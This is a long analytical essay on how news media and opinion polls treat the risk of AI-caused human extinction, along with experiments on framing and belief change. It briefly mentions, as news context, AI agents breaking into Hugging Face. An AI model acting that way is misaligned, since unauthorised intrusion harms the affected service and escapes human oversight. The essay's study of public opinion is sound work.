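Experts' answers to the question are also inconsistent. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median respondent said 5%. Other respondents were asked how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The gap suggests that many respondents came up with a number only when asked. A p(doom) is still a rough sign that a person takes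 the danger seriously, and the difference between 1% and 50% is probably meaningful, though the difference between 10% and 20% may not be.

### How much of this the papers printed

Fast and Horvitz searched every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its attitude to AI and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, but the share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period.

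That tripling comes from only 231 mentions. Fast and Horvitz also counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express that concern.

AI articles began to multiply in late 2009, well before Bostrom's book, after a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists debated whether to limit some research. Fast and Horvitz do not claim that the story caused the rise, and they note that neural networks were reviving at the time. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind the meeting, so he had helped to create some of the coverage he later counted.

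In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) examined 5,846 articles from the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites based in the United States, Britain and India. In the abstract, they report that attention rose tenfold, but by their own counts the monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold. They found the articles through Google and mention signs that it favours recent results, which could inflate the increase.

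Software then labelled each sentence about AI with the kinds of situation it described. For example, "artists warn against AI images" gets the label "Warning", with the artists as speaker. The share of articles with at least one label for danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and "Warning" tripled as a share of all labels. Labels for people making statements and for leaders also became more common, which is consistent with the press quoting experts and executives more.

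Two annotators read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase concerned particular abuses, such as fraud, but sentences about broad or unspecified threats, such as "AI risks", also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the later sample. The pause letter appeared during the period and may have contributed to this rise in vague warnings. The extinction statement can't have caused it, because the Center for AI Safety released the statement on 30 May 2023, a day before the collection stops.

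*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the best figure for the share of coverage that is about extinction. The researchers gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to list the harms each one reported. GPT-4o found harms in 16,312 of them.

| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
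|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk thus appeared in about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of all the AI articles in the collection. This figure is approximate because GPT-4o put about 15% of harms into a plainly wrong category in a test on 1,060 of them, and because most of the articles Allaham and colleagues wanted to read were behind paywalls or had disappeared.

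Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles on harms compared with 6.8%. A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered six countries and looked more closely at the United States. When right-leaning American outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about weak guardrails and unreliable products. This contrast is based on examples rather than a count, and only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets.

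Judging by the vocabulary of the coverage, newspaper readers may have met the idea that AI could cause human extinction mainly through campaigns against killer robots and through fiction, and less often through the argument about misaligned software. Anthis and colleagues used an algorithm to group the words in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024. The group they named "X-risk Campaigns" includes "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", and the one they named "Dystopia" includes "sci-fi". On Twitter, by contrast, the words nearest to their "Existential Risk" group include "take over" and "wipe out".

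### Why North American coverage is more cautious

Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) compared AI news in 12 countries and found North American coverage relatively negative. Piper and Pearman (2026) cite that result in *The Many Morals of AI* and ask whether it reflects a particular worry about AI or a general habit of negative reporting.

They searched 12 English-language news organisations from January 2022 to September 2024. Four were North American (*The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and Canada's *Globe and Mail*), three Indian, three Middle Eastern and two Chinese. Discarding articles that only mentioned AI in passing left 8,924. They then added back 1,000 of the discarded articles from each region for comparison, for a total of 12,924.

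Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a one-sentence moral for every article and reduced it to a few keywords. A moral counted as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 listed words, such as risk, safety, privacy, fairness and trust. Human raters found most of the keywords at least moderately relevant, but the two models' rankings of the most common keywords matched only loosely.

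North American articles about AI carried a cautionary moral more often than those from elsewhere, by 15.1 percentage points. When Piper and Pearman controlled for how negative each article was, the gap fell to 5.0 points, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper they left out. North American papers were also more negative than others in the comparison articles. Based on the models' ratings, a North American comparison article had an estimated 40.8% chance of being negative, against 33.1% for one about AI. In the other regions, the chances were 14.9% to 24.5% for comparison articles and 12.8% to 14.7% for those about AI. Piper and Pearman conclude that much of the caution reflects a wider negativity in North American news, and that readers there shouldn't mistake it for the world's view of AI.

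The conclusion is plausible, but the method can't fully support it. Piper and Pearman told the models to judge sentiment by how a story presents AI, not by how gloomy the story is. An article that presents AI negatively will usually have a cautionary moral for that reason, so adjusting for sentiment removes some of the worry about AI that the adjustment was supposed to isolate. This measure also makes little sense for the comparison articles, where AI was a side issue at most. Some may not have mentioned AI at all, since the search for "AI" also returned stories about Air India.

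An article could also have a cautionary moral without warning of extinction, for example if it was about biased hiring software or a data leak. North American coverage was most negative about AI in politics, and also negative about AI in media, entertainment and law, which suggests that concerns about deepfakes and copyright mattered more than fears of an AI takeover. The collection includes the two public appeals of 2023 but ends seven months before *AI 2027* was published.

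### Exaggeration, neglect or dependence on sources

Only a small share of news articles about AI mention extinction, and studies of leading newspapers also suggest that the press does not exaggerate the subject by covering it too often. *Disappointment or hype* found that three major American dailies stressed everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper between 2020 and 2023, which found more critical reporting than people had assumed. Exaggeration happens within individual stories, when an editor cuts a "probably" or prints a probability without saying what event it refers to.

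Counting articles can't settle whether the press neglects extinction, because that depends on how much coverage the danger deserves. Extinction gets 3% of AI coverage, which may seem absurdly little to someone who accepts the median researcher's 5% estimate of the risk, but more than enough to someone who thinks the risk is imaginary. It is easier to show that the press neglects the reasoning behind the warnings. Two signs of this are the growth in mentions of unspecified "AI risks" that Ryazanov and colleagues found, and the 2015 article that attributed Musk's and Hawking's fears to a lack of morality in machines.

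The evidence fits best with the view that the press takes its tone from its sources. Rasmus Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that industry sources tend to lead the reporting and that journalists often take their claims at face value. *Disappointment or hype* found that articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The media-monitoring company Carma examined 12,000 articles from 2025. It found that 57% were positive and that chief executives were both the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. If the press depends on such sources, its coverage will be mostly positive but will become alarmed when they do.

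This is still an inference, because none of these studies compares daily coverage with the dates of the warnings. Coverage from September 2026 could test it, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that month that the industry needed to pace itself. If journalists follow their sources, extinction should have taken up a much larger share of AI news that month than the 3% it took up from 2022 to 2024.

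## What people say they fear, and how the question changes the answer

The London polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news organisation Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, starting the day after Dario Amodei published his call to pace AI development. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 48% said AI was already "good enough" and preferred to pause its development, while 31% preferred to continue for its benefits. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

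Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The pollsters had surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Asked which danger worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried about humans misusing them.

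The newest of these polls comes from the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (8 October 2026) also reports that eight in ten want AI kept under human control.

Most Americans say they fear AI, but more of them fear the people who use it than the AI itself. Their main worry is closer to *Black Mirror* or *Nineteen Eighty-Four* than to *The Terminator*.

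### One public, many figures

Polls taken in 2026 found that 73% of Americans fear for human survival because of AI, and that 6% count AI among the issues that matter most to them. Both figures may be accurate.

Four other polls help explain the gap. From 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June. In autumn 2025, Yahoo and YouGov asked how likely various outcomes of AI were, and Android Central published the results. In August, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three disasters from a list as the most likely causes of human extinction.

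| Question, in brief | Poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat |
| How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | Politico, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 63% at least moderate, including 17% almost certain |
| How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | Yahoo and YouGov, in Android Central, autumn 2025 | 53% very or somewhat |
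| Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? | YouGov, spring 2026 | 45% very or somewhat |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | The Argument, in Jain, May and June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Which dangers are most likely to cause extinction? (up to three) | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% picked AI |
| Which two issues matter most to you? | The Argument, in Jain, May and June 2026 | 6% named AI |

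The polls span more than a year, so some of the differences reflect the news, and registered voters are not quite the same group as all adults. But The Argument asked the last question of the same voters who gave the 27%, so neither timing nor sampling can explain that gap.

Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can sensibly be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. Quinnipiac also asked respondents to commit to less than YouGov did. It asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, and a person can say yes to that while expecting humanity to survive.

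The answer options matter too. YouGov let people say they were not sure, and 18% did. Excluding those people raises the share who were concerned from 45% to about 54%. Nearly all of Quinnipiac's respondents gave an answer, so undecided people may account for some of the gap between the two polls.

Rating one danger at a time also produces more alarm than choosing among several. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction one at a time, and 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 25% said the same of an alien invasion. When YouGov asked people to choose from a list in August 2025, 16% picked AI and 2% picked aliens. The threat from aliens hadn't changed between the polls, so the drop probably reflects the change in question. Some people seem willing to call almost any disaster at least somewhat likely when asked about it alone,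 and the 25% for aliens gives a rough idea of how many.

Naming AI may itself raise concern. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned that AI would. AI is a technology, so concern about "a technology" should be at least as common as concern about AI. The gap is small enough to be chance, but Tversky and Kahneman's work on availability would predict it, because "AI" brings a picture to mind and "a technology" doesn't. Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers found a similar inconsistency, so expertise evidently doesn't prevent it.

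Most of these questions leave out a date, so a person who expects AI to end humanity in 500 years can give the same answer as one who expects it by 2035. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) set out to replicate and extend a YouGov poll, and avoided this problem by asking about extinction within 10 years and within 50. Its April 2023 poll of 2,444 American adults also asked which threats to humanity's existence were the most likely. Measuring how much the wording matters requires polls like this one, which put several versions of a question to the same people.

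Every question about extinction in these polls named the danger first, so none of them measured how many people would think of it unprompted. The question about top issues comes closest, because it was about politics in general, and it produced by far the lowest figure. The open question in *Scary Robots* doesn't help, because it was about what AI was, not what people feared about it.

Support for a pause varies just as much. In April 2023 YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported one. Public First found 48% support in September 2026. That month Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Public First's question had no middle option, so people who wanted slower progress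 had to choose between pausing and continuing or say they didn't know. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) reports that 22% said they didn't know. A campaigner for a pause and a company opposed to one can therefore each find a majority on their side. Both would have more trouble with Quinnipiac's finding that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

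### Whether concern has risen

The 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show that fear rose over the summer, because the two polls asked different questions. Tracking a trend requires repeating the same question, and Our World in Data, which charts long-run statistics, warns that such data on AI is rare.

YouGov's question about the end of the human race has the longest run among the polls described here. YouGov asked it of a very large sample in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023), within two weeks of the open letter that called for a pause, and again that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a result for late 2024 that appears to belong to the same series. YouGov (2025) reports two more results, and the latest comes from the spring 2026 poll.

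| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Very concerned | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | 19% | 20,810 |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 18% | 1,989 |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% | not given | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | not given | not given |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% | 16% | 1,112 |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% | 18% | 1,099 |

Concern fell by ten points between spring 2023 and the end of 2024, then recovered. By April 2026 it was back where it had started. The smaller samples have a margin of error of about four points each, so the six-point rise between March and June 2025 is only just larger than chance would explain, but the fall and the full recovery are probably real. (The first two polls covered US adults and the last two only adult citizens, which is unlikely to matter much.)

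Concern about extinction fell during 2023 and 2024 while AI systems became far more capable, so people's fear doesn't simply follow what the systems can do. It may follow the news instead, because the first reading came at the height of the argument over the pause letter. That would be agenda-setting or something like it, but six readings in three years are too few to test the idea.

Concern has risen among liberals but not conservatives, a difference that a single national figure could hide. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. In the latest result, from September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. If about three in ten adults are liberals, the rise among them would by itself add nearly six points to the national figure.

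General pessimism about AI has risen more clearly. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a similar rise in Quinnipiac's telephone polls, where the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

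Quinnipiac asked the daily-life question again in late September 2026 and got 53%. Since the earlier poll, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and the heads of the leading companies had called for a slower pace. Neither seems to have changed how people expected AI to affect their own lives.

Gallup (2026) offers some support for the dip in YouGov's series. In its surveys with Bentley University, American attitudes to AI improved for two years, then became less positive in 2026, especially among young adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), based on a survey in late June, also finds young adults more worried and less excited than before. Neither series is about extinction, so they show only that general attitudes to AI have also worsened.

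### Fears other than extinction

In its spring 2026 poll, YouGov also asked about fifteen harms short of human extinction. Each respondent saw a random ten of them, so roughly 730 people rated each one. More people were very concerned about each of these harms than about extinction. The lowest figure, 37% for the reinforcement of social biases, was about twice the 18% for extinction.

Deception ranked highest, with 63% very concerned about misleading fake video and audio and 56% about political propaganda. Many people have seen a fake video, so they would rank deception above extinction if they judge risks by what they can easily recall. They would also do so if they were soberly judging which is more likely to happen.

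People worry more about AI's effect on jobs nationally than about their own jobs. In the same poll, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States. Among workers, 41% expected fewer jobs in their own industry and 36% were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. That last figure has barely changed from 35% in July 2023, despite rapid progress in AI. The share telling Quinnipiac that they expected fewer job opportunities nationally rose much more, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from April 2026 in which 56% of voters said AI hurt job creation and 21% said it helped. Even more voters, 63%, said AI hurt privacy, while 13% said it helped.

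Many people also worry about AI's effect on children and relationships. In YouGov's poll of August 2025, 45% said AI had already had a bad effect on the youngest generations, while 26% said the effect had been good. For dating and romance, 40% said the effect had been bad and 13% said it had been good. In spring 2026, 78% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would lead people to meet face to face less often. These fears resemble the alienation that Cave and Dihal found in stories about machines, and they don't depend on AI becoming superintelligent. They come up much less often in the expert warnings than extinction does.

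None of the polls described here included a question about whether AI would rule people, confine them or use them. In Yahoo and YouGov's poll, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, ten points more than expected it to destroy humanity. Some people therefore seem to expect humanity to survive a loss of control, but Yahoo and YouGov didn't ask what life would then be like. Bitkom came closer to asking about subjugation when it asked Germans about machines taking over the world.

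Questions about power give similar results. In spring 2026, 57% of Americans were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, the second-highest figure on YouGov's list. The figures were 52% for stronger surveillance states and 46% for the concentration of power in technology companies. The title of Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), based on a survey of 5,154 adults in July and early August, summarizes the general attitude. To measure fear of subjugation, a pollster would have to ask separately about rule by machines and rule by people who own machines. Quinnipiac's 52% to 33% suggests that rule by the owners might worry more people, though its question was about harm, not rule.

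### Who is more worried

Until recently, political party made little difference to how much people worried about AI. Clearer Thinking studied concern about sixteen AI issues and found that politics had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Its model based on people's backgrounds explained only 8% of the variation in their concern. Women and more spiritual people worried slightly more.

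The parties now look further apart, but the size of the gap depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (September 2026) reported that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In Politico's poll, about 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, as did about 60% of Donald Trump's voters. In both groups, 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Harris voters were more likely to see a "significant" risk (26% against 17%) and to want a pause (58% against 44%).

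When YouGov let people pick three likely causes of extinction in August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. But 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and Democrats were also more likely to choose a pandemic, so they had fewer choices left for AI. The poll shows where AI ranks among each party's fears but gives little evidence of how large the fear is.

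Politicians may be causing the growing gap. Trump has dismissed the warnings, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, so a voter who knows nothing else about AI can take a side by following one of them. None of these polls tests that explanation, and it fits poorly with opinions on regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

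Women are more pessimistic than men about AI in general, but about as likely to pick it as a cause of extinction. In spring 2026, 50% of women and 40% of men expected AI to have a bad effect on society, and more women than men said they were scared. When asked in August 2025 to choose the most likely causes of extinction, 17% of women and 16% of men picked AI.

Hope about AI varied more with income than fear of extinction did. Among people in households earning more than $100,000 a year, 44% expected AI to be good for society, compared with 24% in households earning less than $50,000. People who earn more may expect a share of the profits, or may already use AI at work. The richer group was also more likely to pick AI as a cause of extinction (21% compared with 15%), but it contained only 242 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

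Younger people picked AI more often than older people did (21% of those under 30, compared with 11% of those over 65). People who feel well informed also worry more. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. This counts against the idea that the fear comes from ignorance, although respondents rated their own knowledge and may have overestimated it. Katherine Ognyanova, who works on the Rutgers survey, says that using AI seems to increase people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

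Public First asked Politico's questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain on the same dates, surveying more than 2,000 people in each country. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, between 55% and 65% in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, says support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain.

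Americans differed mainly in how many held the most extreme view. In the United States, 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries, so the average for the other five must have been about 11%. The share who saw a moderate risk was 26% both in the United States and on average across the six.

Respondents in several of the countries also said they could accept falling behind in AI if it meant a safer approach. But almost half of Trump's voters said the United States should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks.

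All six countries are rich, Western and exposed to much the same warnings. The poll can't show whether people in China or India are as afraid, and Piper and Pearman's work on the news gives some reason to doubt that they are, since coverage there was much less negative than in North America.

### Whether respondents mean it

If Politico's figure is right, about 45 million American adults think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, but few of them act as if they believe it.

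Some respondents probably don't believe their answers. YouGov draws its samples from people who have signed up to answer surveys online, and a few of them click through without reading or give absurd answers for fun. In 2022 the Pew Research Center tested a sample of this kind, and 12% of the adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Such answers distort results most for extreme options like "almost certain", which few people choose sincerely.

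The makeup of a survey panel matters less for measures of the general mood about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade. In a YouGov panel survey at about the same time, 46% expected a negative effect on society. The two questions differ slightly, but the pessimism clearly isn't limited to YouGov's panel.

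Many people who say they fear extinction also use AI. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The frequent users may have been younger, or more impressed by what the tools could do. They may also have thought that the technology is both dangerous and valuable, as several heads of AI companies say they do. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, about twice the figure for the whole public.

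Whether people use AI is a poor test of whether their stated fear of it is sincere. A person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful without changing the chance of extinction. People who worry about the climate take flights for the same reason. Weak evidence suggests that behaviour does follow opinion. YouGov (2026) reported in March that very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% against 61%), but less likely to use it regularly (18% against 28%). Liberals could have other reasons for avoiding it, such as copyright or the electricity that data centres use.

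Political priorities are a better test, because a respondent who names AI as a top issue has to leave out something else. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, and 25% did so without putting AI among their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who did both. Since 6% named AI as a top issue, most of them must have had some other worry, perhaps jobs.

The same figures show how little the belief affects priorities. About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Both numbers are rough because of rounding, but the gap should have been far larger if the first group had firmly expected humanity to die out.

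These voters may be sincere. They may not expect the end to come for a century or two, or they may see no candidate who offers to do anything about AI. Climate change has produced the same pattern. When Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 young people in ten countries in 2021, more than half agreed that humanity was doomed, but green parties did not win landslide victories. When people answer "likely" in a poll, they can be expressing a mood or a distrust of technology companies as well as a forecast.

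Jain and his colleagues at The Argument think the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see it affect their own lives. Jain compares it to abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. The Argument's survey was finished before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September, so its 6% figure may already be out of date. Jain makes no prediction and says that anyone who claims to know the political effects is lying.

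## Whether stories and frames change beliefs and lead to action

Polls measure how many people say they fear AI, but not what made them afraid or whether they will act on that fear. Someone who watches *The Terminator* might worry more about AI the next day, but forget about it within months and never write to a politician. Anyone who claims that stories of catastrophe have political effects needs evidence that the stories change beliefs, that the changes last and that people act on them. Changes in belief are the easiest to study, because a survey can measure them minutes after someone reads or watches something.

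### Killer robots

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human deciding. Campaigners for a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether such language does scare the public, and described the results on Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about their research.

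Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of which featured killer robots. Half the respondents got this question before the ones about autonomous weapons, so that they already had films in mind when they gave their opinions, and the other half got it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's attitudes.

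In the sample as a whole, neither the name nor the reminder of films made a significant difference. Only the most devoted science fiction viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter conclude that science fiction affects policy opinions only in people deeply immersed in it, and that a passing mention of the Terminator has very little effect.

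The researchers' evidence about passing mentions is stronger than their evidence about immersion. They randomly assigned who got the reminder, but respondents had chosen how many films to watch, and people who already distrust intelligent weapons may seek out films in which such weapons go wrong. Such self-selection can't explain everything, because the reminder strengthened opposition among devoted viewers, and random assignment should have made those who got it and those who didn't equally distrustful beforehand. But devoted viewers were a small part of the sample, so any estimate for them is rough.

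The experiment also can't measure how decades of films have affected the whole population. Nearly all Americans have heard of the Terminator. If the film had made everyone more fearful, it would have raised fear equally in both halves of the sample, and the experiment would show no difference between them.

In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that the same share of people supported the campaign whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. But she thinks the name affects media coverage. If so, a frightening phrase could draw public attention to an issue through the press even though it doesn't increase support among survey respondents.

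But opinions on these weapons can change. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), a reply to Carpenter in Duck of Minerva, another researcher reports that public support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. By Scheufele and Tewksbury's standard, this is closer to ordinary persuasion than to framing, because it gives people a reason they didn't have before. The two sets of results suggest that people respond more to claims about a weapon's purpose than to its name.

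### Films that viewers find realistic

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, examined how beliefs about AI on screen relate to beliefs about real AI. They began with focus groups of film students, computer science students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001* and other films. The participants talked more about bias, privacy and surveillance than about doomsday. Only one thought a doomsday like the Terminator's was realistic, but expected it to look nothing like the film. This participant described an AI, brilliant in one way and stupid in another, that destroys the world by accident while trying to optimise a product, much as Bostrom's paperclip maximizer does.

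In spring 2020, Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States. About half said AI could replace human jobs, and 19% said it could take over the world. Respondents who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe AI could take over the world.

Beliefs differed more between people who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically and people who thought it doesn't. The percentages below come from counts Nader and colleagues published. The first and last rows exclude people who gave a neutral answer about the belief.

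| Belief | Among people who find AI on screen realistic | Among people who find it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

Nader and colleagues report all five differences as statistically significant. The difference on taking over the world looks doubtful, because it compares 108 people out of 455 with 33 out of 175, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The last row also fits poorly with the view that films make people afraid, since the people who found AI on screen realistic were more hopeful. They may have been thinking of friendly machines. When asked what images came to mind, more respondents chose helpful robots (647)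 than killer robots (527).

These results are all correlations, and the cause could run in either direction. A film about a machine takeover might persuade someone that a takeover is possible. But someone who already believes this will find the film more realistic, and may have watched it because of that belief. Calling such a film realistic is also close to saying that a takeover could happen, so the two answers would tend to be correlated even if no film changed anyone's mind.

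*Black Mirror* got the highest rating for realism, with 57% finding its portrayal of AI realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films. The portrayal was positive according to 26%, negative according to another 26%, and a mix according to 40%. Nader and colleagues suggest that balanced stories may influence people more because they seem more believable. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not test it by showing an episode to a random half of the participants. They only asked people to rate the series from memory.

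They also describe how *Black Mirror* became part of a political argument. When New York's police acquired robot dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020, many residents thought of "Metalhead", an episode in which similar machines hunt people. City Council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the decision, and the police lost the contract in April 2021. The episode gave opponents a vivid comparison, but police robot dogs might have been unpopular without it.

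Research on the news has the same difficulty establishing causes. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, an American study, found that people view AI science more negatively than science in general. It notes that the press has been paying more attention to AI's dangers, but leaves to future studies the question of whether media exposure causes the negative views.

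### Headlines, definitions and a book talk

Experiments that randomly assign material give firmer evidence about news and argument than these surveys do about films. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, for example, headlines about extinction slightly raised concern about it. Information can also weaken ideas that fiction encourages. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, gave people different definitions of AI. According to its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the two most effective definitions helped participants understand that AI detects patterns in data, and made them focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. If viewers have learned from *Terminator 2* to watch for the moment a machine becomes self-aware, a plain definition may easily correct that.

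The survey at Harvard on 11 March 2026 examined the effect of a longer argument. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares report in their own paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, that 89 people completed the survey both before and after the event.

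Both surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Kestin and Soares calculated the average from the midpoints of the ranges, and it rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

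| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The share of people who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, and people also became more confident in their estimates.

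The pattern in the table is what one would expect if the arguments persuade people on first hearing and have less effect on people who already know them. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people surprised by the talk might have judged in hindsight that they had known very little. The figures for experts also depend on just two people who changed their answers.

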